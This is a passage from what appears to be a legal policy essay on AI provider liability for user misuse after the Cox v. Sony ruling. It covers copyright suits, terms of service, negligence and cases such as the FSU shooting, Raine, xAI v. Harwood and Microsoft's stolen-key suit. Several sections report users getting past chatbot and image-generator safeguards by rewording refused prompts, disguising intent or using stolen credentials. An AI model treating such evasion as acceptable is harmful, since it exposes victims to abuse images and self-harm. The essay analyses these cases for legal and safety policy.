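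The New York Times and the Daily News had asked to add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft. Stein refused because they had not shown "good cause" for changing their complaints. That standard concerns whether their reason for the change was good enough, so the refusal doesn't show that the new theories were legally wrong. Ziff Davis also dropped its claim. Stein dismissed the publisher's claim without prejudice for nine newer models, including GPT-5, so it could try again if it found evidence of inducement.

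The music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics dropped their contributory claim too.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are still pursuing contributory copyright claims against Midjourney. In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on those claims, a move that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* describes as copying OpenAI's successful strategy. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reported Midjourney's argument that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. The studios answered in August that Cox leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

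The studios are right that inducement is still a ground for liability, since Thomas kept it, but it is less clear that their facts fit. One allegation in the lawsuit, summarised in Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, is that Midjourney publicly shows pictures of the studios' characters to attract customers. If its staff chose those pictures for advertising, this resembles the 1911 *Ben Hur* case, in which the film company had advertised its film for the infringing use. If the pictures only appear in an automatic display of whatever users have made, the parallel is much weaker. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney objected in its reply that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties.

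The other allegation is that a bare prompt can produce a character it does not name. This is good evidence for direct liability, because nothing the user supplied makes the picture unlawful. It is weaker evidence for contributory liability, which requires Midjourney to have encouraged a user who infringed.

Judge John Kronstadt does not appear to have ruled on the motion, and the parties are still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that another judge approved an agreement between them on 29 September, under which Midjourney will copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control.

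### Filters as evidence of knowledge

The claim against Anthropic shows what was wrong with the older rule. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the publishers' first version of the claim in March 2025. When they tried again, they argued that Anthropic's own filters proved it knew about specific infringements. They alleged that Anthropic had introduced the filters after finding their lyrics in its chatbot Claude's answers. They also alleged that it had collected prompts and outputs to improve the filters, learned of a user's request each time a filter triggered, and studied the cases in which users got past them.

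Anthropic denied this, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 6 October 2025), Lee held that the allegations made it plausible that Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific infringements. She did not need to consider the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge.

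Suppose two companies each receive 100 requests for song lyrics. The first has a filter that stops 95 and records the other five. The second has no filter and keeps no records, so its model prints the lyrics all 100 times. Under Lee's reasoning, the first company knows about five specific infringements and the second may know about none, so the more careful company is easier to sue. Courts could limit the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as Posner did, but a plaintiff would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

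Cox removes this penalty for contributory claims. The five recorded failures prove only knowledge, which is no longer enough to establish liability. The filter now counts in the first company's favour, because Thomas treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had discouraged infringement.

The records could still hurt the company. If a court decides that the company itself made the copies, records of earlier failures could help show that it infringed wilfully. A finding of wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 a work. For the 500 songs listed in the publishers' complaint, the maximum would rise from $15 million to $75 million. Cox does not apply outside copyright, where a flagged account can be central to a case, as in the stalking lawsuit against OpenAI.

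The same change removes a reason to build filters. Under the older rule, a company that learned of specific copies had to take simple measures against them or risk liability. Now a company that does nothing is not contributorily liable, provided it has not encouraged the copying. Sotomayor warned that Cox could abandon its policy of responding to infringement and that internet providers could sell connections to known infringers "without lifting a finger". In one of her examples, a customer tells the shop he needs a new connection because another company cut him off for piracy. Similarly, an AI company could apparently sell a subscription to someone who said a rival chatbot had banned him for copying novels.

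Others are less worried. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcome the ruling as a correction. Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 for the extra protection. The Act protects online services that meet conditions such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Sotomayor argues that providers no longer need this protection because nobody can sue them for serving a known infringer.

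An AI company has more reason than Cox to keep its safeguards. Cox never faced a serious argument that it had made the copies itself, but the publishers suing OpenAI argue that OpenAI did, and each copy a filter stops is one fewer for them to sue over. The lack of a filter can also still support a claim of inducement if there is other evidence of it. The incentive to keep safeguards is weakest when the user supplies the work, for example by uploading a film still and asking the model to alter it. The user is then more likely than the company to be treated as the one who made the copy, so the direct infringement claim against the company is weak, and the Cox ruling has now made the contributory claim weak as well.

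Congress could restore the incentive. The Congressional Research Service mentions defining "materially contributing" in the statute or making some of the 1998 act's conditions mandatory. Ochoa doubts that Congress could agree on a text that satisfies the main interest groups.

### NVIDIA's scripts

The first detailed ruling on Cox in an AI case went against NVIDIA. Customers use the company's NeMo Megatron toolkit to build and train their own language models. Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, allege that the toolkit included scripts (small programs) that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a collection of training data. The Pile contained about 196,640 books, and the authors say theirs were among them.

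NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief filed nine days after Cox that its toolkit was a general-purpose platform, like internet access. Customers could use it to train models on licensed or public-domain text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. NVIDIA warned that otherwise the supplier of any cloud service or data tool could be liable for what customers did with it. The *Nazemian Supplemental brief re Cox Communications* (2026) replied that the plaintiffs were complaining about "bespoke" scripts.

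On 5 May, Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory infringement claim against NVIDIA go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that he looked at the scripts, not the toolkit, and that the plaintiffs had alleged the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also accepted the inducement theory. NVIDIA had argued that inducement requires promotion or advertising, but Tigar held that advertising is only one example and that writing and distributing code to download copyrighted files could be another. This fits the Grokster test, which covers affirmative steps other than advertising.

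The court tested only the authors' allegations, not their evidence. NVIDIA says that the download function was off by default, that customers had to change the script to use it, and that it worked with any dataset, which would mean the scripts have lawful uses. NVIDIA also says that the authors have not identified any customer who used the scripts to download The Pile. NVIDIA can't be liable for contributing to a customer's infringement unless a customer infringed.

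### Whole product or single feature

Tigar's decision to judge the scripts separately was probably the most important part of the ruling. The toolkit as a whole would have easily passed the Sony test, as would almost any general-purpose model. If courts judge features separately, plaintiffs can look for one with no lawful use, but if courts always judge the whole product, an AI company can hardly ever be liable for a service tailored to infringement, and plaintiffs will have to prove inducement instead.

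The legal result again depends on which denominator the judge uses. Suppose customers use a toolkit 10,000 times and run its download script in 50 of those uses, and the script fetches pirated books every time. Infringement is then 0.5% of the toolkit's uses and 100% of the script's.

| Whole service | Part judged separately | Lawful uses of that part |
|---|---|---|
| Cox's internet access | One repeat infringer's connection | Many, such as e-mail and work |
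| NVIDIA's toolkit | Scripts that download The Pile | None, according to the authors |
| ChatGPT | An outsider's customised version named "Remove Paywall" | Probably few |
| ChatGPT | Its ability to repeat a memorised article | Some, such as short quotations |
| Midjourney | Its ability to draw a studio's character | Disputed |

A court could divide a product too finely. Sony's recorder would have failed the test if the judges had considered only its ability to make tapes of films for sale. Any tool has some use that is always unlawful, so if plaintiffs could define a feature by its misuse, the Sony decision would no longer protect any product.

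The patent rule behind the Sony test offers a more sensible limit, because it covers a component "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement even when it is part of a larger machine. Thomas wrote that the two routes to copyright liability track patent law, so courts can reasonably judge a component separately if the company made it as a separate thing. NVIDIA's scripts meet that condition because somebody wrote them for a particular job. A chatbot's ability to recite an editorial doesn't, because it is a side effect of training on billions of pages, which OpenAI has tried to reduce.

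On this approach, general-purpose chatbots would mostly not count as tailored to infringement, but the tools that companies add to them might. A preset for drawing a particular film character without a licence would be a separate component, and so might a version of a model that a company had fine-tuned on song lyrics. The customised "Remove Paywall" version of ChatGPT would probably be a separate component too, but an outsider built and supplied it. OpenAI would say that it supplied only the platform, which has many lawful uses.

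The scripts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Pile held more than the disputed books, and NVIDIA says it trained its Megatron 345M model on other portions. NVIDIA could argue that downloading those portions is a lawful use. The authors could answer that a script that downloads the entire collection always includes the books. It may therefore matter a good deal whether customers could download only some portions.

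Judging components separately, as Tigar does, also gives companies better incentives. A company has to justify an infringing tool itself and can't protect it by putting it inside a large and useful product, as it could under a whole-product rule. Removing the tool also doesn't affect customers who don't use it.

### Ignored notices

Six days after Cox, another federal judge in California let a contributory infringement claim survive, but for different reasons. The photographer Michael Grecco said Twitter had done nothing after he sent it takedown notices about 111 of his photographs. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong applied the older test of knowledge and material contribution. She distinguished Cox in a footnote, reasoning that Twitter had received notices and taken no action, and that Grecco had alleged wilful infringement.

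Lawyers disagree about how much weight this deserves. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) tentatively takes it to mean that the *Cox* ruling does not protect a company that ignores notices of specific infringing works, because Cox had at least tried to discourage its subscribers from infringing. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, suspects that Frimpong had written most of her opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. He points out that Cox had also received many notices.

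Goldman has the better argument. Cox's warnings to subscribers helped show that it had not induced infringement, but failing to send warnings does not by itself induce infringement. Frimpong herself held that Twitter's failure to remove the pictures did not show an aim of promoting infringement, and Twitter clearly had lawful uses. Neither of the routes that Thomas left open applied, so the contributory claim had no basis.

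Frimpong also held that ignoring the notices could make Twitter a direct infringer, because keeping the pictures up was then its own act. Cox would not apply to that claim. But on 9 June another California judge rejected a similar argument in a case against YouTube, and Goldman thinks an appeals court could reverse every part of the Twitter decision.

Even if the theory survives, it fits only some AI services. A copyright holder can send X a notice to take down a picture that Grok has posted, or ask Midjourney to remove one from a public gallery. ChatGPT generates each answer anew, so there is usually no stored copy for the company to remove. A publisher that complained about a copied article would in effect be asking OpenAI to filter out future copies.

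### Vicarious and direct liability

The Supreme Court declined to review vicarious liability in Cox, so the older law still applies to companies that profit from an infringement they could have stopped. The appeals court had cleared Cox because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A chatbot with a fixed monthly price resembles Cox's service in this respect, but some AI companies charge by use. The music publishers alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a customer's software requests their lyrics and again when Claude supplies them, and that the lyrics attract users. In October 2025, Judge Lee found these allegations sufficient for their vicarious claim to proceed.

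Control still matters for vicarious claims, though it no longer does for contributory ones. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA because the authors had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not what customers did with them, but he allowed the authors to try again. A chatbot's host does have control over its users' requests, and a working filter is good evidence of that control, so some of the old penalty for building safeguards may persist in vicarious claims.

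Cox does not affect direct infringement claims, several of which concern what AI companies did before any user typed a prompt. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (June 2026), Lee refused to dismiss a suit by adult film makers who say Meta downloaded their work through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train its models. In a separate case, authors have added claims that Meta distributed their books through BitTorrent and enabled others to copy them. MLex observed that Cox may matter less in that case, which concerns Meta's own use of BitTorrent, than in cases about what chatbots produce.

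In those output cases, the ruling makes it more useful for a company to argue that the user made the copy. Before Cox, a company that won this argument could still be liable for knowingly helping the user infringe. Now such a company has very nearly won the whole case, unless it encouraged the copying, supplied a tool for it or profited directly from it.

The copyright holder could still sue the user, but Thomas acknowledged that because online infringement is so widespread, pursuing individuals "does little to stem the tide". Suing ChatGPT users would be harder still, because the publishers would have to identify the people behind 24 conversations in logs from which OpenAI has removed personal details.

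## Does a user's misuse relieve the provider?

Since Cox, a provider has nearly won an American copyright case once it persuades the court that the user made the infringing copy. Outside copyright, the same argument helps less. A user's misuse may defeat one claim, reduce the damages on another and make no difference to a third. Providers have tried to settle in advance, by contract, whether misuse relieves them of liability.

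### What users agree to

*Terms of (Ab)Use* examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. Two people coded each set against 59 questions and resolved their disagreements. All six sets made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the rules, and liable if other people complained about them. None accepted any company liability for outputs, and none explained how users could control those outputs. Every company reserved the right to suspend or close the accounts of people who broke the rules.

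The researchers concede that it may be fair to hold users responsible for what they type. They object to terms that also make users responsible for outputs, because outputs also depend on a model the company trained and a system prompt the company wrote. Under such terms, Arve Hjalmar Holmen would be responsible for the murder story that ChatGPT invented about him. The researchers argue that these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which protects consumers from terms that breach good faith and create a significant imbalance at their expense.

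Business customers get more protection, at least on copyright. Microsoft (2024) promised to defend commercial customers sued over the output of its AI services and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used its built-in guardrails and filters. Customers must prove they complied with Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, which include a system prompt telling the model to avoid infringing. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer similar protection to businesses that build on its models, but exclude customers who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, and those who disabled or ignored safety features.

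These exceptions are mostly sensible. A business that switches off a filter was in the best position to prevent the copy. The "should have known" condition also resembles Cohen's idea of the blameless user, since it protects someone who gets a copied page by accident but not someone who was trying to get one. Both promises, however, concern intellectual property, so they don't cover a fake nude or a false claim that someone committed a crime.

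### People who never agreed

Suppose a woman who has never used Grok wins $1 million from xAI over a picture that a user made of her. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes xAI's terms, which require users to indemnify the company, or repay its losses, for claims that arise from their outputs. That promise does not reduce her award, because she is not a party to the contract. It gives xAI a separate claim against the user, but xAI can collect only what he is able to pay. If he has $20,000, xAI bears the other $980,000.

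The promise may be hard to enforce even against the user. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1987 that an indemnity covers a company's own negligence only if the contract says so expressly, and the clause that Techdirt quotes doesn't mention negligence. If Texas law governs the terms, xAI could struggle to recover its losses in cases where a jury had found it negligent.

Many of the people in Grok's pictures have accounts on X, and the contract has some force against them. Four people are suing xAI in San José over sexualized images, and the company wants to move the case to Texas. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, xAI says three of them clicked "Got it" on notices of updated terms and kept using X. Their lawyers reply that xAI hasn't shown what the sign-up screens looked like, and that one account dates from 2009, when the terms had no clause binding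 users to later versions. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user.

Another California judge has already rejected a similar request in a privacy case, finding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexually explicit pictures of her, and xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that her New York suit breached its terms (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). These disputes are mainly about where to sue, and whichever judge hears the case must still decide who is to blame for the pictures.

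### Helping a wrongdoer

An injured person can claim that the provider aided and abetted the user, but the Supreme Court has made this hard to prove. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their sites and removed too little of its material. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group much like any other user. The Court also said that the more remote the help, the stronger the evidence a plaintiff needs that the defendant knowingly assisted.

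The Court applied the same principles to physical products in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling to them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that the allegations showed indifference at most. She contrasted the gun makers with the drug company in a 1943 case, which had pressed a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than any lawful practice could need.

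A chatbot's provider also serves millions of people on the same terms, so both rulings help it. But a chatbot helps a wrongdoer more directly than Twitter did, because it writes an answer to that person's request. On Thomas's scale, the plaintiff should therefore need less evidence of knowledge. Usually, though, nobody at the company has read the request, so the company is not a conscious participant unless courts treat it as knowing whatever its model processes. A plaintiff has a better chance if an employee handled the account, as the woman suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's stalking alleges.

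In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a 2005 federal statute protects gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products. Congress passed it after American cities began suing gun makers under ordinary accident law. No such statute protects AI companies, so the ruling does not excuse them from claims of negligence or defective design.

### Misuse that a maker should expect

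In negligence and product cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company wanted the harm or knew the particular user. *Foreseeable misuse* is improper use that a product's maker could reasonably expect and may have to design against. In 1968, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had to take reasonable care to make its cars safer in collisions, even though crashing is not a car's intended use. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

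Most kinds of misuse of a general-purpose model are foreseeable, because providers publish tests for them. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect plaintiffs to quote AI executives' public warnings to juries, and company lawyers to respond by advising executives to be less candid. Filters created the same problem under the old copyright rule. VandeHei and Allen expect the companies to reply that they warned often and worked hard to reduce the harm.

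Foreseeability is therefore seldom the difficult issue, and the parties will argue mostly about whether a safer design was reasonable. A provider has a good defense if the proposed safeguard would have blocked many lawful requests, but a weak one if competing products refused the same requests with little downside, as three did in the Reuters test of Grok.

Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a *superseding cause*, which breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves a guest's door without a working lock can't escape liability by blaming the intruder. A plaintiff suing an AI company would compare a safeguard against abuse to the lock.

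A company can also deny that it sold a product. In May 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbot expressed. Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but a dangerous answer both expresses ideas and results from the model's training.

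### Dividing the damages

If the provider is liable, *comparative fault* reduces what it owes in proportion to the other parties' share of the blame. The effect of the user's misuse depends on whether the user is also the person who was hurt.

If a user misuses a model and suffers a $1 million injury, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the user and 60% on the provider, the provider owes $600,000. If the jury instead puts 55% on the user, the provider owes $450,000 in California, which reduces damages in proportion to the user's fault, whatever the percentage. In Florida the provider owes nothing, because since 2023 the state has barred most claims by people who are more than half to blame.

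Now suppose the user hurt a stranger, and the jury assigns 90% of the fault to the user, 10% to the provider and none to the victim. The victim's claim is still worth $1 million. The provider owes $100,000 if each defendant pays only its own share, or up to the full $1 million under joint and several liability. The provider may therefore owe more than in the first example, even though the user's misconduct is much worse.

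Juries set the percentages by judgement, without a formula. They therefore face the earlier problem of deciding how much of a rise in harmful outputs to attribute to users and how much to the provider.

### The Florida State University shooting

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises its arguments that a chatbot isn't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

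On that account, the gunman needed little effort and did not have to get around any safeguard. Requests that look ordinary give a provider little warning, although the ease of making them might seem to weaken OpenAI's position. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A hypothetical example shows why that defence has force. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about firearms, and ten of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, and nobody could expect the police to investigate them all. The monitor would do much better if it analysed whole conversations, because few people who ask about guns also ask about crowds or express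 a wish to kill. The families' case therefore depends heavily on what else was in the gunman's chats.

If the families prove negligence, the gunman's guilt may not reduce OpenAI's share of the damages. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court held that a shopping centre sued over a shooting in its car park could not shift part of the fault to the attacker, because the state's rules for dividing fault did not cover deliberate wrongs. A 2023 law changed this for property owners but did not mention software.

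The state is pursuing OpenAI as well. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has accused the company of facilitating the shooting and opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). He also filed a civil suit on 1 June with ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). In September, Mealey's reported that a federal judge had sent the suit back to state court (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

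On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without outside guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). There is no reported ruling on that request or on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the families' suits. Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, though Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

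Uthmeier also wants a new law that would impose fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal suggests some doubt about how far existing law reaches, though he may simply want stronger penalties.

### Adam Raine

In the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI argues that the 16-year-old misused its product. It says he disguised his intentions, and it cites terms that forbid users to bypass safeguards and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. A jury that accepted this argument could assign him part of the fault, which would reduce his family's damages in proportion under California's rule. OpenAI can also argue that it did not cause his death, because American courts have traditionally been slow to hold others responsible for a suicide.

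The family responds that teenagers lie about their age and their feelings, so a company that offers a chatbot to the general public should expect it. They also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the kind of pretext he used, and that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If the system did flag those messages, the pretext did not stop it from detecting the risk, and the question is why the conversations continued.

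OpenAI's point that ChatGPT directed him to support resources more than 100 times has the same weakness. The safeguard worked in the sense that the model kept detecting the danger. But the need to warn one child so many times was also a sign that warnings were not enough, and a person in the same position would have told someone.

The family alleges that OpenAI used blocking technology for copyrighted text but not for conversations about self-harm, which is an argument about alternative design. If the company could stop one kind of answer, it could probably have stopped another. The comparison is imperfect, because matching text against an index is easier than judging a teenager's state of mind, and abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could do harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the lawsuit, but American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using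 a later fix to prove earlier fault. There is no reported ruling on the misuse defence.

### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, for using Grok to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It was one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. Harwood also faces eight state charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI says he uploaded ordinary photographs to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. The company alleges that he opened accounts under false identities, that Grok refused him on "numerous occasions", and that he kept altering his prompts until some worked.

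xAI wants damages, a permanent ban and an order that Harwood pay its costs if his victims sue the company. In its complaint, quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". It also reports that it has suspended 52,222 accounts this year and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child-exploitation tips, leading to at least 244 arrests.

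If the allegations are true, Harwood is guilty of something terrible, and his persistence leaves no doubt about what he wanted. But xAI's safeguards may still have been inadequate. A reworded request that succeeds on the third attempt suggests a weaker safeguard than one that succeeds on the three-hundredth, which would mostly reflect the user's determination. The reports don't give the number of attempts, but xAI's logs should contain it.

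xAI could also have used the refusals as evidence about the account. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, someone who can try fifty times has a 92% chance of getting at least one image. If the company closes an account at its third refusal for sexual images of children, that chance falls to 14%, or 26% if the person opens a second account. Such a rule could have prevented much of the harm without any improvement in the filter. Very few innocent users would trip this filter, and the company could have a person review an account before closing it.

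Harwood kept using the system for five weeks after xAI announced its January restrictions, so it matters whether xAI had closed his accounts before his arrest in February. Stanciuc notes that the company's theory moves responsibility "from the system to the person at the keyboard". The complaint could return some responsibility to xAI, because plaintiffs suing the company can cite it as proof that xAI's system had identified what a user was asking for and later produced it for him.

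Techdirt, whose writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should answer for what users do, still finds the suit hard to take seriously from a company whose owner had promoted editing people into bikinis. The same article describes a suit against xAI over a man who allegedly chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models and used it to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of his stepdaughter. If users choose a service for its weak safeguards, their determination to misuse it is no defence for the provider.

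Courts have often let a company sue a customer for breaking its rules, so xAI may well win against Harwood. A win would establish that he broke the contract, and possibly that he must repay some costs, but it wouldn't bind his victims, who are not parties to the case. As of July, Harwood had not publicly responded, and there is no reported ruling.

### Microsoft and the stolen credentials

Among these cases, users went to the most effort in the one behind Microsoft's lawsuit over abuse of its image tool. The company sued a group in December 2024, alleging that it had stolen API keys, which identify paying customers to the service, and used them to make harmful pictures with the DALL-E image generator, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft said that the group's members also bypassed safety controls and sold access to others. In early 2025 the court let Microsoft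 seize a website that the group relied on, and the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. No final judgment has been reported, and collecting money from the defendants would be difficult.

Harwood used accounts that xAI had opened for him, and nobody says that he broke into anything. The members of this group never had permission to use the service. Their requests also appeared to come from legitimate customers, so Microsoft could not easily use the account's history against them. A celebrity who sued Microsoft could still ask why the filters failed and whether the company should have noticed that the pictures requested with a customer's key had suddenly become very different. But a jury would probably assign Microsoft a small share, if any.

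### Effort and warning

| Dispute | Effort by the user | Warning to the provider | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University | Little, by OpenAI's account | Disputed | Motion to dismiss families' suits pending; state suit in state court |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Disguised intentions | 377 flagged messages, according to the family | No reported ruling on misuse |
| xAI v. Harwood | False identities, altered prompts | Repeated refusals | No reported ruling |
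| Microsoft's action | Theft and sale of access | Hidden behind real customers | Website seized, four defendants named |

How hard a user worked to get a harmful output is a reasonable first guide to blame, and it probably predicts how a jury would divide fault. It is a poorer guide to the legal tests. In Taamneh and Smith & Wesson v. Mexico, the Supreme Court looked at what the supplier knew and intended, and the wrongdoer's effort played almost no part. In product law, effort matters only by comparison with what a reasonable design would have required. An hour of rewording to get past a safeguard counts in the provider's favor if a reasonable safeguard would have failed in a minute, and against the provider if a reasonable one would have held for a week.

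A hosted service also keeps a record of a user's efforts to get around its safeguards. Each refused prompt makes the user look worse but gives the provider more warning about the account, so continued evasion can weaken the provider's defence. The gunman's questions may have required almost no effort and given OpenAI almost no warning, which is why OpenAI may have a better defence against the families than against the Raines. The defendants Microsoft sued went to great trouble and hid it behind other people's accounts, so both their effort and the lack of warning favour Microsoft.

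Blaming the user is least convincing as a defence for a provider in the case of requests on X for bikini pictures of strangers, because each request took one typed line and appeared publicly under the sender's account name.

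## How far can the copyright tests guide misuse policy?

Copyright law settles few disputes over misused models. Other laws cover fake nude photographs, false claims that someone committed a crime, and help with a shooting, and Justice Sotomayor pointed out in Cox that the ruling covers only contributory copyright claims. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, repeats her point but still finds a broader principle in the decision, that responsibility should generally rest with the person who directly did the harm, not with the company whose service that person used in an unintended way. Many products have both lawful and unlawful uses, and Lyons fears that large damages for customers' misconduct would keep useful ones off the market. This is the best argument for borrowing the copyright tests when writing rules on misuse, and it justifies borrowing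 some parts of them.

### The parts that carry over

Copyright's protection for tools with wide lawful use carries over well to misuse policy as a limit on remedies. If a court or legislature banned an image editor because some people abuse it, everyone else would lose the editor too. A misuse rule should therefore restrict specific requests, features and accounts first, and restrict a whole model only when nothing narrower works.

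Lyons adds that Cox extended this protection to services whose providers have an ongoing relationship with their customers and could in theory monitor them. That extension is harder to defend outside copyright, because a hosted service can refuse one request without affecting others.

The copyright tests' focus on promotion applies to misuse policy almost unchanged. A company that advertises a way to undress classmates in images has chosen that use, and a judge can see this from the advertisement without assessing the company's engineering. The rule also places no burden on careful companies. The one change needed is that the promotion must concern the harm itself, not just adult images in general.

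The copyright approach to purpose-built features can also guide misuse policy, for a similar reason. Judge Tigar considered NVIDIA's download scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit, and a regulator could do the same with a "remove clothing" button in a photo editor. A developer chose to build the button and could remove it without changing the rest of the editor.

Cox took away most of the force of ignored warnings in copyright law, but misuse policy has good reason to keep counting them. A warning usually identifies one account or one wording, so acting on it affects few innocent people. A provider's own flag is a better warning than a MarkMonitor notice, because the flag identifies the account and preserves the request, while the notice identified only an internet connection. A stranger's complaint is a reason to review an account but a poor reason to close it, since people would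 otherwise use false complaints to silence one another.

### The parts that do not

The Sony test applies to a product as a whole, and a general-purpose model nearly always passes. It doesn't help a provider decide whether to refuse more drug questions, check users' ages or close a particular account. Judging components separately helps only when someone built the component for a particular purpose. Grok's ability to put a stranger in a bikini came from ordinary photo editing, so a court could not have singled out one component as unlawful.

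The test also gives no weight to severity. Suppose two models each answer ten million questions a year. One copies song lyrics in 10,000 of its answers, and the other provides a working recipe for nerve gas once. The second does better on the test because a larger share of its use is lawful, but nearly everyone would be more worried about it.

Requiring intent excuses a careless provider. The hypothetical service C, which did whatever harmful thing its users asked, passes both tests if nobody at the company wanted the harm. Hacking law has a similar problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit some prosecutions over AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Requiring intent makes sense before sending someone to prison,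 but much less sense before making a company pay for an injury, since carmakers and hotels pay for injuries caused by their carelessness.

Money also repairs copyright losses unusually well. If a court wrongly excuses a supplier, a film studio loses licence fees, and a later payment can more or less make up for them. Payment can't withdraw an abuse image of a child once people have copied it, or revive the victims of a biological attack. The justices in Sony could leave some infringement unpunished for the sake of a new technology because a mistake would do only modest harm. The same leniency would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

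Every kind of after-the-fact liability, including negligence, is a weaker deterrent when the harm is very large. A company worth $100 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for 1% of it at most, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. For such harms, requiring companies to show safeguards before release is likely to prevent more harm than letting victims sue afterwards.

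### The cheapest preventer

The main alternative to the copyright tests comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so courts should put the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea by asking which party was best placed to compare those costs and act on the comparison.

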